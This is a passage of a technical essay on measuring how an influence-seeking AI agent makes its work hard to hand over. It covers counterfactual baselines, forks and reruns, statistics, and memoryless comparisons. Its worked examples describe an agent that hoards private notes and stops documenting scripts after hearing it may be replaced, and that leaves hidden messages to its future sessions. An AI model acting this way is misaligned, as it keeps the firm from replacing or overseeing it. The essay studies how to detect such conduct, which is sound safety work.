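Replaying every workflow once under both agents would fill in the table reliably only if each agent did the same thing every time. If each workflow had a 40% chance of lock-in under the deployed agent and an independent 30% chance under the baseline agent, one replay of each would show, on average, 28 of every 100 workflows locked in only under the deployed agent and 18 only under the baseline agent. Control forks, which rerun a workflow from the same point with the same model, would show how often a workflow changes cells by chance.

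### Workflows that would have been locked in anyway

Even a perfect count of the workflows locked in only under the deployed agent could miss some in which influence-seeking played a part. For example, a workflow might have so many undocumented quirks that any agent would lock it in by the tenth month. The deployed agent seeks influence by keeping what it knows in private notes, which locks the workflow in by the fourth month. If the evaluator compares the deployed agent with the baseline after twelve months, the workflow is locked in under both and adds nothing to the excess, even though influence-seeking tied the firm to its agent six months early.

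Greenland and Robins define an excess case as one that would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. An etiologic case is one in which the exposure played a part, even if it only made the disease occur sooner. All excess cases are etiologic, but an etiologic case might have occurred by the end of the study anyway.

They illustrate the difference with an invented group of soldiers exposed to radiation in a weapons test. Within 20 years, 24 develop leukaemia, whereas 18 would have without the radiation. The radiation may have caused six cases and had no effect on the rest. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, so that six fell within the 20 years instead of just after. The excess is six either way, but the radiation played a part in 25% of cases under the first explanation and in all of them under the second. A larger study would not show which explanation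 is right.

Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, explain this through sufficient causes, sets of conditions that together produce an outcome. For liver cancer, one set might be a gene deletion and a toxin, and another a virus and alcohol. In their invented study of 100 pairs of people, identical except for the deletion, five people with it and three without it have liver cancer after 12 years. The difference is two, but the deletion contributed to three of the five cases. One of those three people was later exposed to the virus and alcohol as well, and would have had cancer by the end of the study anyway. The difference can therefore undercount the cases the deletion contributed to, even when the pairs are perfectly matched.

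For the invoice firm, private notes might be part of one sufficient cause of lock-in and suppliers' quirks part of another. If the two agents differ only in influence-seeking, then influence-seeking played a part in at least 10 and at most 40 of the 40 locked-in workflows. Monotonicity fixes the number of excess cases at 10 but does not lower the maximum of 40. If the agents differ in other ways too, those differences could account for all 10 excess cases, so the minimum falls to zero.

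Measuring when lock-in happens captures some of what the final count misses. Greenland and Robins recommend measures such as years of life lost when timing matters. The evaluator could freeze each folder every three months and estimate how many months earlier, on average, lock-in occurs under the deployed agent than under the baseline. In *How many are affected?*, Poole (2010) warns against leaving death and other competing events out of models of timing. Here, a competing event might be a firm closing a workflow in the fifth month, before anyone could find out whether it would have become locked in.

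### Separating the excess from chance

The number of actions a takeover requires varies so much between runs that an excess of 18 could easily be luck. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each coding task ten times on the same code, and the run with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34 in cost, so a run's cost commonly falls between the typical cost divided by 1.34 and the typical cost multiplied by 1.34. If takeovers varied as much, a single successor run would commonly take 60 to 107 actions on the deployed agent's folder and 46 to 83 on the memoryless agent's.

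Pairing removes some of this variation. The evaluator gives both agents the same workflow $w$, calculates the difference $e_w = K_w(d) - K_w(b)$ and averages the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the gain for model evaluations. With $N$ workflows, standard deviations $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_b$, and a correlation $\rho$ between the two agents' takeover costs, the variance of the mean difference is

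$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_d\sigma_b}{N}$$

A workflow with difficult suppliers tends to have a high switching cost after either agent, so $\rho$ should be positive. If the standard deviations are equal and $\rho$ is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that evaluators can detect differences several times smaller if they both pair results and average over repeated answers.

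Ten takeovers of one folder measure how hard that folder is to take over. To find out what the first agent would have left if it had done the year again, the evaluator needs to rerun that agent's year. More reruns of one workflow also eventually stop helping, because they do not reduce the variation between workflows. In Miller's example with right-or-wrong answers, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance, but no number of repeats removes more than two thirds of it.

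Reruns and quarterly copies of the same workflow resemble one another, so the evaluator cannot treat them as independent evidence. Miller's remedy is to cluster the standard error. If $e_{i,w}$ is the $i$-th paired difference from workflow $w$, and there are $M$ differences in all, it is

$$SE = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_w \Big(\sum_i (e_{i,w} - \bar e)\Big)^2}$$

Clustering adds up the differences within each workflow before squaring the total, so differences in the same direction widen the interval. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent.

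The effect could be as large in the invoice example. Suppose the evaluator has 25 workflows with ten paired reruns each, a mean excess of 18 actions and a standard deviation of 40, and the reruns of any one workflow are almost identical. The 95% confidence interval is about 13 to 23 actions if she treats all 250 differences as independent, and about 2 to 34 if she clusters by workflow. If she has only the invoice firm, she has one cluster, and she can learn about that firm from reruns but not about what the agent does elsewhere.

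An alternative is the bootstrap, which draws workflows at random with replacement, recalculates the mean excess and repeats this thousands of times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, draws whole clusters. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, which matters because three baselines give three chances of finding an excess by luck. *Handoff Debt* drew individual runs instead, although many of its handoff points came from the same tasks, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

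An interval does not account for the uncertainty from choices the evaluator made only once, such as the successor's instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows in simulations that intervals are too narrow when they ignore the choice of prompt, judge and temperature (a setting for how random a model's output is), and that adding items makes this worse. The evaluator would therefore have to vary the instructions, because adding workflows would not help.

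An interval that includes zero is not evidence that the excess is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests for negligible differences with equivalence bounds, which are limits fixed in advance within which a difference is too small to matter. If the firm decides that a difference of up to five actions in either direction would not matter, an interval from −3 to 4 supports the claim that there is no important excess, while one from −12 to 14 is too wide to show whether there is one.

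### Averages that hide extreme cases

A mean excess of 18 actions across 100 workflows could come from 18 extra actions in every workflow, or from 600 extra actions in each of three workflows and none in the other 97. The even pattern looks like a general habit of untidy filing. The uneven one might come from an agent that makes itself hard to replace only where it expects to be replaced, so those three workflows would be the ones to investigate.

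The median would be zero in the uneven case, so a study that reports only medians could miss such an agent. *Handoff Debt* reports only medians for most of its effort figures. A limit on the successor's actions can also hide the agent. If every takeover stops at 200 actions, a folder that needs 700 looks the same as one that needs 200.

Large differences in both directions can also cancel out. In the study of code cleanliness, the median difference in input tokens between the cleaner and messier code was only −4.5%, but the differences for individual tasks ranged from −47% to +44%. The evaluator should therefore report each workflow's excess alongside the mean, as well as the number of workflows whose excess is above a limit set in advance.

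Some of the extreme cases will be due to luck. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that a few coding problems cost far more than the rest, and that the expensive problems also varied most from run to run. If a workflow shows 600 extra actions, the evaluator should run both agents on it again and judge it only by the new runs, because she chose it for its extreme result.

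## Repeating the same workflow with a different agent

To calculate an excess, the evaluator needs to know what the baseline agent would have done with the same invoices. She can have it repeat the work in three ways.

| Design | What the evaluator does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | Gives the baseline agent the invoices from the first day, in its own copy of the firm's systems | What would this agent have left after the whole year? |
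| Fork | Copies everything partway through the deployed agent's year and lets the baseline agent continue | What difference would changing agents at that point have made? |
| Log scoring | Shows the baseline agent the recorded situations and compares its choices with the recorded ones | What would this agent have done next in each situation the deployed agent reached? |

Only rerunning the whole workflow measures all the lock-in an agent creates. Suppose the deployed agent starts recording exceptions as free text in the first week, and the baseline agent takes over after nine months. The baseline agent inherits that text and the scripts that read it, so it will probably write another script of the same kind. The folder would then be hard to take over whichever agent did the last three months of the year.

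Let $F_t$ be the mean takeover cost at the end of the year if the baseline agent replaces the deployed agent after month $t$. The excess splits into two parts:

$$K(d) - K(b) = [K(d) - F_t] + [F_t - K(b)]$$

A fork measures only the first bracket. The second is the lasting effect of the deployed agent's first $t$ months. In the invented figures for the memoryless baseline, $K(d)$ was 80 actions and $K(b)$ was 62, an excess of 18. If $F_9$ were 77, a fork after nine months would show 3 of those 18 actions and miss the other 15.

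The experiment by Jin and colleagues comes close to full reruns, because every model worked through the same chains of bugs from the start. But the experiment did not have the same successor continue from each model's code, so it does not show which model's code was hardest to continue.

### What a fork inherits

An agent that takes over partway can also pick up its predecessor's habits. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, gave language models series of dependent tasks, such as purchases that had to fit together and stay within one budget. They changed the model after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions and measured habits such as the length of its search queries. If $v_X$ and $v_Y$ are the averages for models $X$ and $Y$ when each works alone, and $v_{X\to Y}$ is the average for $Y$ after it inherits $X$'s history, the shift is

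$$\pi_{X\to Y} = \frac{v_{X\to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y}$$

A shift of zero means $Y$ behaves as it would alone, and a shift of one means it behaves like $X$. Working alone on the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the budget and verification more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it mentioned them almost as rarely as the smaller model did.

Replacing the history with summaries weakened these shifts. It also raised the average share of later tasks that the larger model completed after taking over from the smaller one, from 23.7% to 29.9%. That was still less than the larger model achieved when it had done the earlier sessions itself, perhaps because taking over also meant inheriting the smaller model's purchases and plans. A baseline agent that takes over a folder of long private notes might likewise start writing them too, which would shrink the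 excess. The evaluator could withhold the deployed agent's log, but Ganz and colleagues found that this can help or hurt the model that continues.

Early steps can commit a run to a worse course even when the agent stays the same. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports 240 restarts of coding runs that had failed. The agent started over with the budget that remained after an average of seven steps. It succeeded in 39% of the restarts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. The researchers restarted only where they expected restarting to help, so the gap would probably be smaller at a typical step.

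### How far a run departs after a change of model

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how much switching models partway through a run alters the rest of it. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, attempted software issues from SWE-bench Verified in about 900 runs. Gonuguntla forked the original runs at 30% and 70% of their length. For each fork, a script re-executed the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the software environment. The other model then continued in one copy with the earlier conversation in view, and the original model continued in another as a control.

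The table shows the average edit distance between the commands in each fork and those in the rest of the original run. Edit distance here is the number of commands one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. The last column shows how much of the rest of the original run the new model repeated before it first did something different.

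| Change of model | Fork at | Control fork | Changed model | Excess over control | Recorded steps still valid after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B to 14B | 30% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 3.2% |
| 4B to 14B | 70% | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 34.4% |
| 14B to 4B | 30% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 8.0% |
| 14B to 4B | 70% | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 39.4% |

All four confidence intervals for the excess exclude zero. About three quarters of the early changes altered the first command after the fork. In the early control forks, the first command differed in 35% of the smaller model's forks and 6% of the larger model's.

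The control forks matter most for the 4B model. Gonuguntla had set the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable, but the model's own reruns still had an edit distance of 0.67 after an early fork. Without these reruns, an evaluator would have attributed the full distance of 0.94 to the change of model. The excess of 0.27 may underestimate the effect of that change, though, because the distance cannot exceed 1 and was already 0.67 by chance.

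In five forks, across three tasks, changing the model also changed whether the agent solved the task. None of the 359 control forks changed the result. This evidence is weak because the original runs solved only 0 to 3% of the tasks. The experiment, which Gonuguntla calls a pilot, used one agent program, one benchmark and 30 tasks in each set of runs. The two models were also quantised (compressed to need less memory) in different ways, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the model from that of the software running it. Edit distance is also a poor proxy for takeover cost, because two agents can type different commands and leave equally tidy files.

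### What recorded logs can answer

Gonuguntla also used these runs to test a form of log scoring. Each change of model would need a prediction, and an obvious one from the log is the result that the second model got when it did the same task alone.

The prediction was correct for 97 to 100% of the forks, but only because nearly every run failed. In five cases, the run succeeded or was predicted to succeed, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them.

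Logs are better suited to questions about single decisions. In the "mock replay" of *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a new model receives the recorded tool results, and the evaluator compares its conclusions with the original model's. This could show whether a baseline agent would also have saved the first freight exception as free text. But if it would have made a table instead, the next recorded situation still contains the free-text file. The replay never produces the folder that the baseline agent would have built, so no successor can take it over.

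When the new model acts differently from the recorded one, a simulator can supply the results of its actions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), GPT-5.5 continued from situations recorded with GPT-5.4, while another model made up the tool results. As a check, GPT-5.4 also continued from its own recorded situations, and its rates of various kinds of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use. Prediction errors were largest where the simulated environment poorly matched the real one. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate more from logs alone, but only if the deployed agent occasionally made the choices the baseline agent would have made.

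### Replacing the agent at a chosen step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes five changes that an evaluator can make at a step of a recorded run before letting it continue:

- She can have the same agent make its decision again.
- She can force a particular action, such as saving the exceptions in a table.
- She can replace a tool result, such as a supplier's answer.
- She can edit the history that the agent sees.
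- She can replace the policy, so that another model makes every decision from that step onward.

Replacing the agent at the first step gives a full rerun of the workflow, and replacing it later gives a fork that keeps the earlier steps. The control is to have the same agent decide again from the same point, so that any difference is due to chance.

Forking the workflow at several dates can also show when a folder became hard to rescue. Changing an early decision also changes every later one, so even an unimportant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still makes a detectable difference, and calls it the point of commitment. For the invoice firm, this might be the last month in which replacing the agent would still have lowered the takeover cost.

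The effects of two decisions can overlap, just as the excesses over different baselines can. For example, if allowing free-text exceptions causes trouble only once a script depends on them, undoing either decision removes the whole problem. Shah divides such a shared effect using Shapley values, which average what each step contributes across different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial example with two such steps, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, each close to half the known total of 0.91.

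Shah tested these methods only on artificial models with known answers, by redrawing decisions rather than replacing one language model with another. Tools with real side effects were out of scope.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, applied a similar control to work closer to the invoice case. Their agents run the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, send emails and correct stock records. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action, $a'$, for step $t$. The original agent then continues from there. Canale and Soulis compare the result with a paired placebo, in which the agent's own action $a_t$ is put back at the same step and the agent continues in the same way:

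$$\text{repair} = s_t(a') - s_t(a_t)$$

Here $s_t(a)$ is the share of five continuations that complete the task after action $a$ at step $t$. In one run, all five continuations succeeded after a corrected email, compared with one after the agent's original email, so the correction raised the success rate by 80 percentage points. Another model proposed changing a refund one step earlier, but no continuations succeeded after that change, compared with three after the placebo.

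Canale and Soulis selected runs in which the agent failed reliably. As a placebo, they restarted these runs at random steps with the agent's own actions, and 27.7% of the continuations still succeeded by luck. After they subtracted the placebo result, the apparent benefit was −0.6 points. The results come from one simulated environment and small agents, and a single model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

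To apply this to lock-in, the evaluator would replace success with takeover cost and the changed action with a changed agent. If $\bar K_t(a)$ is the mean takeover cost at the end of the year, over several continuations by agent $a$ from month $t$, then

$$\hat E_t = \bar K_t(d) - \bar K_t(b)$$

This method compares the baseline agent's forks with control forks of the deployed agent. Comparing them with the firm's actual folder would be less reliable, because that folder is the result of one run and some of its difficulty may be due to luck.

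### Checking that a restored copy behaves like the original

Forks work only if the copy continues as the original would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how a copy can appear identical to the original and still fail to do this. They saved snapshots of a test environment in 24 states and restored each one five times. The copies had identical hashes, which are short codes computed from the saved data that change if any of it changes. A fixed script then chose the next actions, with no language model involved.

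The environment made tool calls fail at random, as a supplier's website might. When the five copies of each state used the same random seed, they agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the live run in 9 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The snapshots had not recorded the live run's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the copies started the sequence again while the live run was already partway through it. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, the copies matched the live run in all 24 states.

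Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that researchers report a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between a restored copy and a reference run under a fixed rule for choosing actions. The reference has to be the live run or one rebuilt by repeating all the earlier steps, because copies compared only with each other can share the same fault. A certificate should also show that the check can detect errors. The hash check caught all 45 small changes they made to saved data, but it did not cover the random-number position, because the saved data did not include it.

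How closely the runs must agree depends on the claim. The evaluator needs exact replay to say what would have happened in the firm's actual year. If she is comparing average takeover costs, repeated continuations from the copy must match those from the reference within a margin she set in advance. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same seed, and none of four comparisons gave the same answer. A system they controlled reproduced all 34 calls.

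The certificate must also cover the outcome being studied. In the random-failure experiment, the final grade never differed between the copies and the live run, so checking grades alone would have missed the problem. An evaluator studying lock-in would need to compare the folders and their takeover costs, because the books might balance in every copy even if the folders differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how much such departures change a language model's behaviour.

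Other researchers have used weaker or narrower checks. Gonuguntla compared the success or error codes of 11,702 re-executed commands, and all but one matched, although commands can return the same code with different output. Canale and Soulis check every tool result byte for byte before they change anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports results only if its check passes, and leaves out a set of airline tasks because the replay did not reproduce the benchmark's own scores.

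A full rerun avoids the need to restore a mid-year state, but the simulated firm may still differ from the real one. The evaluator can test this by rerunning the deployed agent too. If taking over the folders it produces in these reruns typically requires 50 actions, but taking over the real folder required 80, the real year may have been unlucky, or the simulation may lack something that made the work difficult.

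### Suppliers and clerks who answer back

To test every agent on the same invoices, the evaluator needs simulated suppliers and clerks who know the same facts in each run and respond to whatever the agent does. She cannot reuse recorded replies, because a supplier's answer makes no sense if the baseline agent asked a different question or never wrote at all.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tests simulated users of coding agents in three ways. First, the simulator writes the next reply at each point in a recorded session, and the researchers compare it with the real one. In a longer version of this test, the simulator writes three replies in a row, because its mistakes can build on one another in a rerun. Second, the researchers reword the sessions to check that the simulator doesn't depend on their exact phrasing. Third, they replay each session with one agent that repeats the actions the real user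 objected to and another that avoids them, and measure how often the second does better.

The last test is the most relevant to lock-in. A simulated clerk who accepts everything would never ask for an explanation of the tax script, so an agent that documents its work would have no chance to leave a clearer folder than one that doesn't. The evaluator could include known events, such as a clerk asking to take over one supplier, and check that the simulated clerk behaves as the real one did.

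### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Restore the firm's systems to the first day and cut the copy off from the real bank, suppliers and mail server. Stored model responses do not guarantee this. In a test of *NovaFabric* (2026), a replay that used them still tried to connect to a real server, and only 2 of 10 replays finished their work.
2. Give every agent the same invoices, instructions, tools and simulated people. Schedule website failures by date rather than drawing one for each call, since an agent that makes more calls would otherwise face different failures.
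3. Start every agent with the permissions the deployed agent had on the first day, and let each ask for more under the same rules. Granting the baseline agent everything the deployed agent held in the twelfth month would hide any difference in how they acquired access.
4. Set one budget that lets every agent finish. In one set of Gonuguntla's runs, the larger model used up its 50 steps without submitting an answer in 24 of 30 tasks, compared with 17 for the smaller one. An unfinished folder could be hard to take over for that reason alone.
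5. Run the deployed agent and each baseline agent several times from the first day. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.80 and then 0.10 on the same expense-reimbursement task. Across 60,000 coding runs, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. They recommend calculating in advance how many runs an expected difference requires.
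6. Keep the unsuccessful runs as well as the successful ones. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found that complete reruns turned some failures into successes and some successes into failures, so repeating only the disappointing runs would favour whichever agent got the extra attempts.
7. Freeze every folder on the same dates and run the same takeover test on each. If the timing of lock-in matters, add forks at several dates, each with its own control forks.

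## The memoryless baseline

The memoryless agent is usually the easiest baseline to build. It needs no new training, because the evaluator can clear the deployed agent's memory between sessions. She first has to find everywhere that information from earlier sessions could persist.

### Where an agent's past can persist

Engineers often call language models stateless. As *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains, this means only that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it. The product around the model can still store logs, profiles and documents and add them to later prompts. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that carry state between sessions, also count permissions, credentials and triggers for later action. At the invoice firm, the agent's past could persist in these places:

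| Place | Example | Does a memoryless run clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Messages and tool results from the session | Yes, when the session ends |
| Private notes | The agent's file of notes to itself | Yes |
| Retrieval store | A database of past cases, from which software adds relevant ones to the prompt | Yes |
| State held by the model's provider | Saved conversations, a profile of the firm | Yes, if the provider allows it |
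| Shared files | Scripts, the exceptions list, the ledger, the mailbox | No |
| Permissions and scheduled jobs | A login to a supplier's portal, a script that runs every night | No |
| Trained weights | Whatever the model learned in training | No |

Shared files usually have to stay, because the task would change without them. An agent that found no ledger in the morning could not tell which invoices the firm had already paid. But private and shared files are not always easy to tell apart, because agents leave notes and intermediate results as ordinary files in the project folder, as *Memorix* (2026) describes. One workable rule is to treat a file as private if only the agent reads it. This rule would remove the agent's notes to itself but keep the exceptions list, which the clerks also use.

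Some private information remains after a session ends. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of coding agents and found that OpenCode saves whole sessions, including tool outputs, in a database. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a claim from one session could reach a second through a user profile, a memory file or a reusable script, even though the second session never received the first's transcript. An evaluator who cleared only the conversation would leave all three in place.

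The evaluator can test whether the memory is gone by planting a fact that the agent could learn only from an earlier session. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) did this with a team's decision about which of two equivalent login modules to use. Both models tested always chose correctly with memory, but without it they called the choice a tie and guessed, wrongly every time. Since the guesses were so one-sided, the evaluator should repeat the test with the other answer as the correct one.

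Session length also matters. An agent that starts fresh every morning forgets far more than one that starts fresh every month, though both fit the definition of memoryless.

Providers also cache text they have recently processed, which makes it cheaper to send again but gives the model no new information. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026), sending a 10,000-token history to a new provider cost about 13 times as much as resending it to one that had cached it. But the new provider cost 46.8% less than the old one did without its cache. An evaluator who measures takeover cost in money should therefore start every successor with an empty cache.

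### What the comparison isolates

Suppose the office manager tells the invoice agent that the firm may move the agent's work to a cheaper model. The deployed agent records this in its private notes and stops documenting its scripts. The memoryless agent no longer has the remark the next day, unless somebody also put it in an email. Switching costs above the memoryless baseline can reveal strategies like this one, which need private recall across sessions.

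Removing an agent's memory does not remove a disposition in its weights, because every session uses the same model. The model could write opaque scripts in each session without remembering that it had done so before. Tangled work does not require memory. The agents that Orlanski and colleagues tested began each checkpoint without the earlier conversation, and their code was still 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as code in the human repositories.

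The agent can also leave itself messages in shared files. A comment such as "do not merge with the freight script" could be a sensible warning or an instruction to its next session. Whether models can hide such notes from a reader needs a separate test. Files can also influence an agent without containing a message. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that insecure code in a project makes the code agents add less secure, and that the effect grows with the amount of insecure code. If the first week's script is hard to read, later sessions may copy its style.

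Whatever the disposition does without private recall contaminates the memoryless baseline and drops out of the excess.

### Harmless effects in both directions

Memory makes an agent better at its job, which can make it harder to replace. Suppose the deployed agent has noted privately that one supplier sends every March invoice twice. It deals with the duplicates in seconds, but a successor that has only the shared files must work this out or pay twice. A memoryless agent must rediscover the fact each time unless it records it in a shared file, where a successor could also find it. The deployed agent's work is therefore harder to take over, even though the agent only learned from doing it. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) makes a similar argument about consumers, without measuring the effect. People who leave an AI system after years lose what it has stored about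 them, and a right to transfer that history would reduce the loss.

The opposite error comes from an agent that cannot remember its earlier work. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave coding agents a series of related requirements. Without information about earlier turns, their rate of reusing their own functions was 30.0%. When they received a list of those functions, the rate started at 82.9% and declined to 58.9%. Part of the difference may come from the encouragement to reuse code that accompanied the list.

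Forgetting had some benefits in that experiment. The agents without memory opened about twice as many files per turn (27.7 against 13.5) and reused more of the project's existing code. Still, a memoryless invoice agent might write three scripts that each handle freight slightly differently, and a successor would have to work out which one to trust. This would raise the baseline's takeover cost and shrink the excess, perhaps enough to hide influence-seeking.

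Both errors can occur in the same year and partly cancel each other out. Running the takeover with and without the deployed agent's notes helps reveal the useful-memory error, and counting duplicated scripts in the memoryless agent's folder helps reveal the other. A trial as short as the three-bug chains of Jin and colleagues may not reveal either error.

### What memory does to behaviour

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 varied an agent's memory while holding the model fixed, and measured cooperation, task success or safety. The results indicate how much a memoryless agent might differ from the deployed one, but they do not measure switching cost, because none of the experiments had a successor take over the work.

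Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play repeated games in which the players do better together if they cooperate but each has a reason not to. They tested seven models in four games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many earlier rounds the players could see, from none to 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. These are three of the cooperation rates:

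| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 1.4% | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods Game | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

For Gemma, the apparent effect of a long memory depends on the baseline. Eighty rounds of history raise cooperation by 8 percentage points compared with no history, but lower it by 42 points compared with two rounds. An evaluator therefore cannot determine from a single comparison with a memoryless agent whether more memory makes a behaviour more or less common.

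A long history could change behaviour because of its content or just because it makes the prompt long. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the content mattered. The invoice evaluator could use this control by giving one agent a notes file of the usual length about unrelated suppliers.

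Training also changed how a model responded to its history. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the Trust Game with 80 rounds of history visible rose from 34.8% to 100% after the model was trained further on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods Game. An effect of memory found in one model may therefore not hold for another.

### When simple memory beats elaborate memory

An agent with a purpose-built memory system does not always do better than one with a simpler record or none. Ding and colleagues collect several studies that found this, two of which used baselines close to the memoryless agent.

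Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents series of related problems in six fields. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database with confusing table names, and scores more if it needs fewer queries. An agent that remembers what the names mean should improve, although a reorganisation of the database halfway through makes some of its knowledge out of date. Each system also attempts every problem as if it were the first. If $\bar r_{\text{mem}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{none}}$ are its average rewards with and without memory, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average, the normalised gain is

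$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{mem}} - \bar r_{\text{none}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{none}}}$$

The numerator is a difference, like the excess, but in reward rather than takeover cost. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full conversation history, had a gain of 25.4%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and 7.8% with a notepad it kept itself. The notepad is closer to the invoice agent's file of notes. Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, did as well as the full history, at 20.2%. The size of the excess could therefore depend on which memory system the firm installed.

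It could also depend on when the evaluator measures. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let coding agents manage their own memory over 400 steps of visual puzzles. The table gives the agents' accuracy.

| Model | No memory | Peak | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
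| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The fall from the peak may look larger than it is, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. But two of the models ended up scoring lower than they did without memory. In another test, GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrote its lessons while it could see the correct solutions. Its average accuracy on 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory fell from 58.5% to 38.5%. An invoice agent's notes might similarly help it in the third month and mislead it by the twelfth. Its folder could then be easier to take over than the memoryless agent's at first, but harder later.

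Deleting a bad note does not necessarily remove its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent that follows a mistaken rule produces a record from which it can later infer the same rule. Across three models and three benchmarks, agents that stored records of past tasks succeeded in 53.5% of new ones on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored only the lessons they had drawn. Agents that kept the records but wrote fresh guidance for each task, then discarded it, reached 59.9%. Scripts written under the guidance of six months of notes may likewise lead the agent to write the same notes again, which is another reason to start the memoryless run on the first day.

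Memory can even create a habit that training did not. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that at first refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. The agent then completed three rounds of ordinary software tasks and summarised its strategies. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which records of past success pointed towards a bad decision, such as offering a refund that nobody had requested. Several leading models made the bad decision in more than 60% of these cases.

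Suppose the invoice agent's notes record that the office praised it whenever it settled an exception without involving the clerk. The agent might stop involving the clerk altogether, and the clerk would lose track of how the work is done. The resulting switching cost would be part of the excess over the memoryless baseline, even if training had never favoured a policy that seeks influence.

### Giving the agent part of its memory

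Because removing all memory changes so much at once, the evaluator can also run versions that keep some of it:

| Version | What passes between sessions, besides shared files | What the successor receives |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | Shared files |
| Task facts only | Fixed fields, such as a supplier's name and billing rule | Shared files |
| Memory the successor can read | All the agent's notes | Shared files and the notes |
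| Deployed agent | All the agent's notes | Shared files |

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the successor needs 62 actions after the memoryless agent, 75 after the agent that remembers only task facts, and 80 after the deployed agent. Then 13 of the 18 extra actions appear once the agent can remember facts about suppliers, and the other 5 appear only when it can also remember other things, such as the manager's remark in May. The 13 actions are not necessarily harmless, because an influence-seeking agent could rely on supplier facts that it never writes into the shared files.

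Someone has to decide whether a program or the agent itself records the facts. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents procurement projects in which the user cancelled, reordered and repeated steps. Without step-by-step reasoning, a Qwen model completed 38% of projects correctly when it had only the transcript and 55% when it also saw an accurate checklist. An unverified ledger that the agents wrote themselves worked better than the checklist, but the checklist worked better on a benchmark that depended on recognising a cue. If a program fills in the fields, the agent cannot use them to leave itself messages, but it may do the work worse than it would with its own notes.

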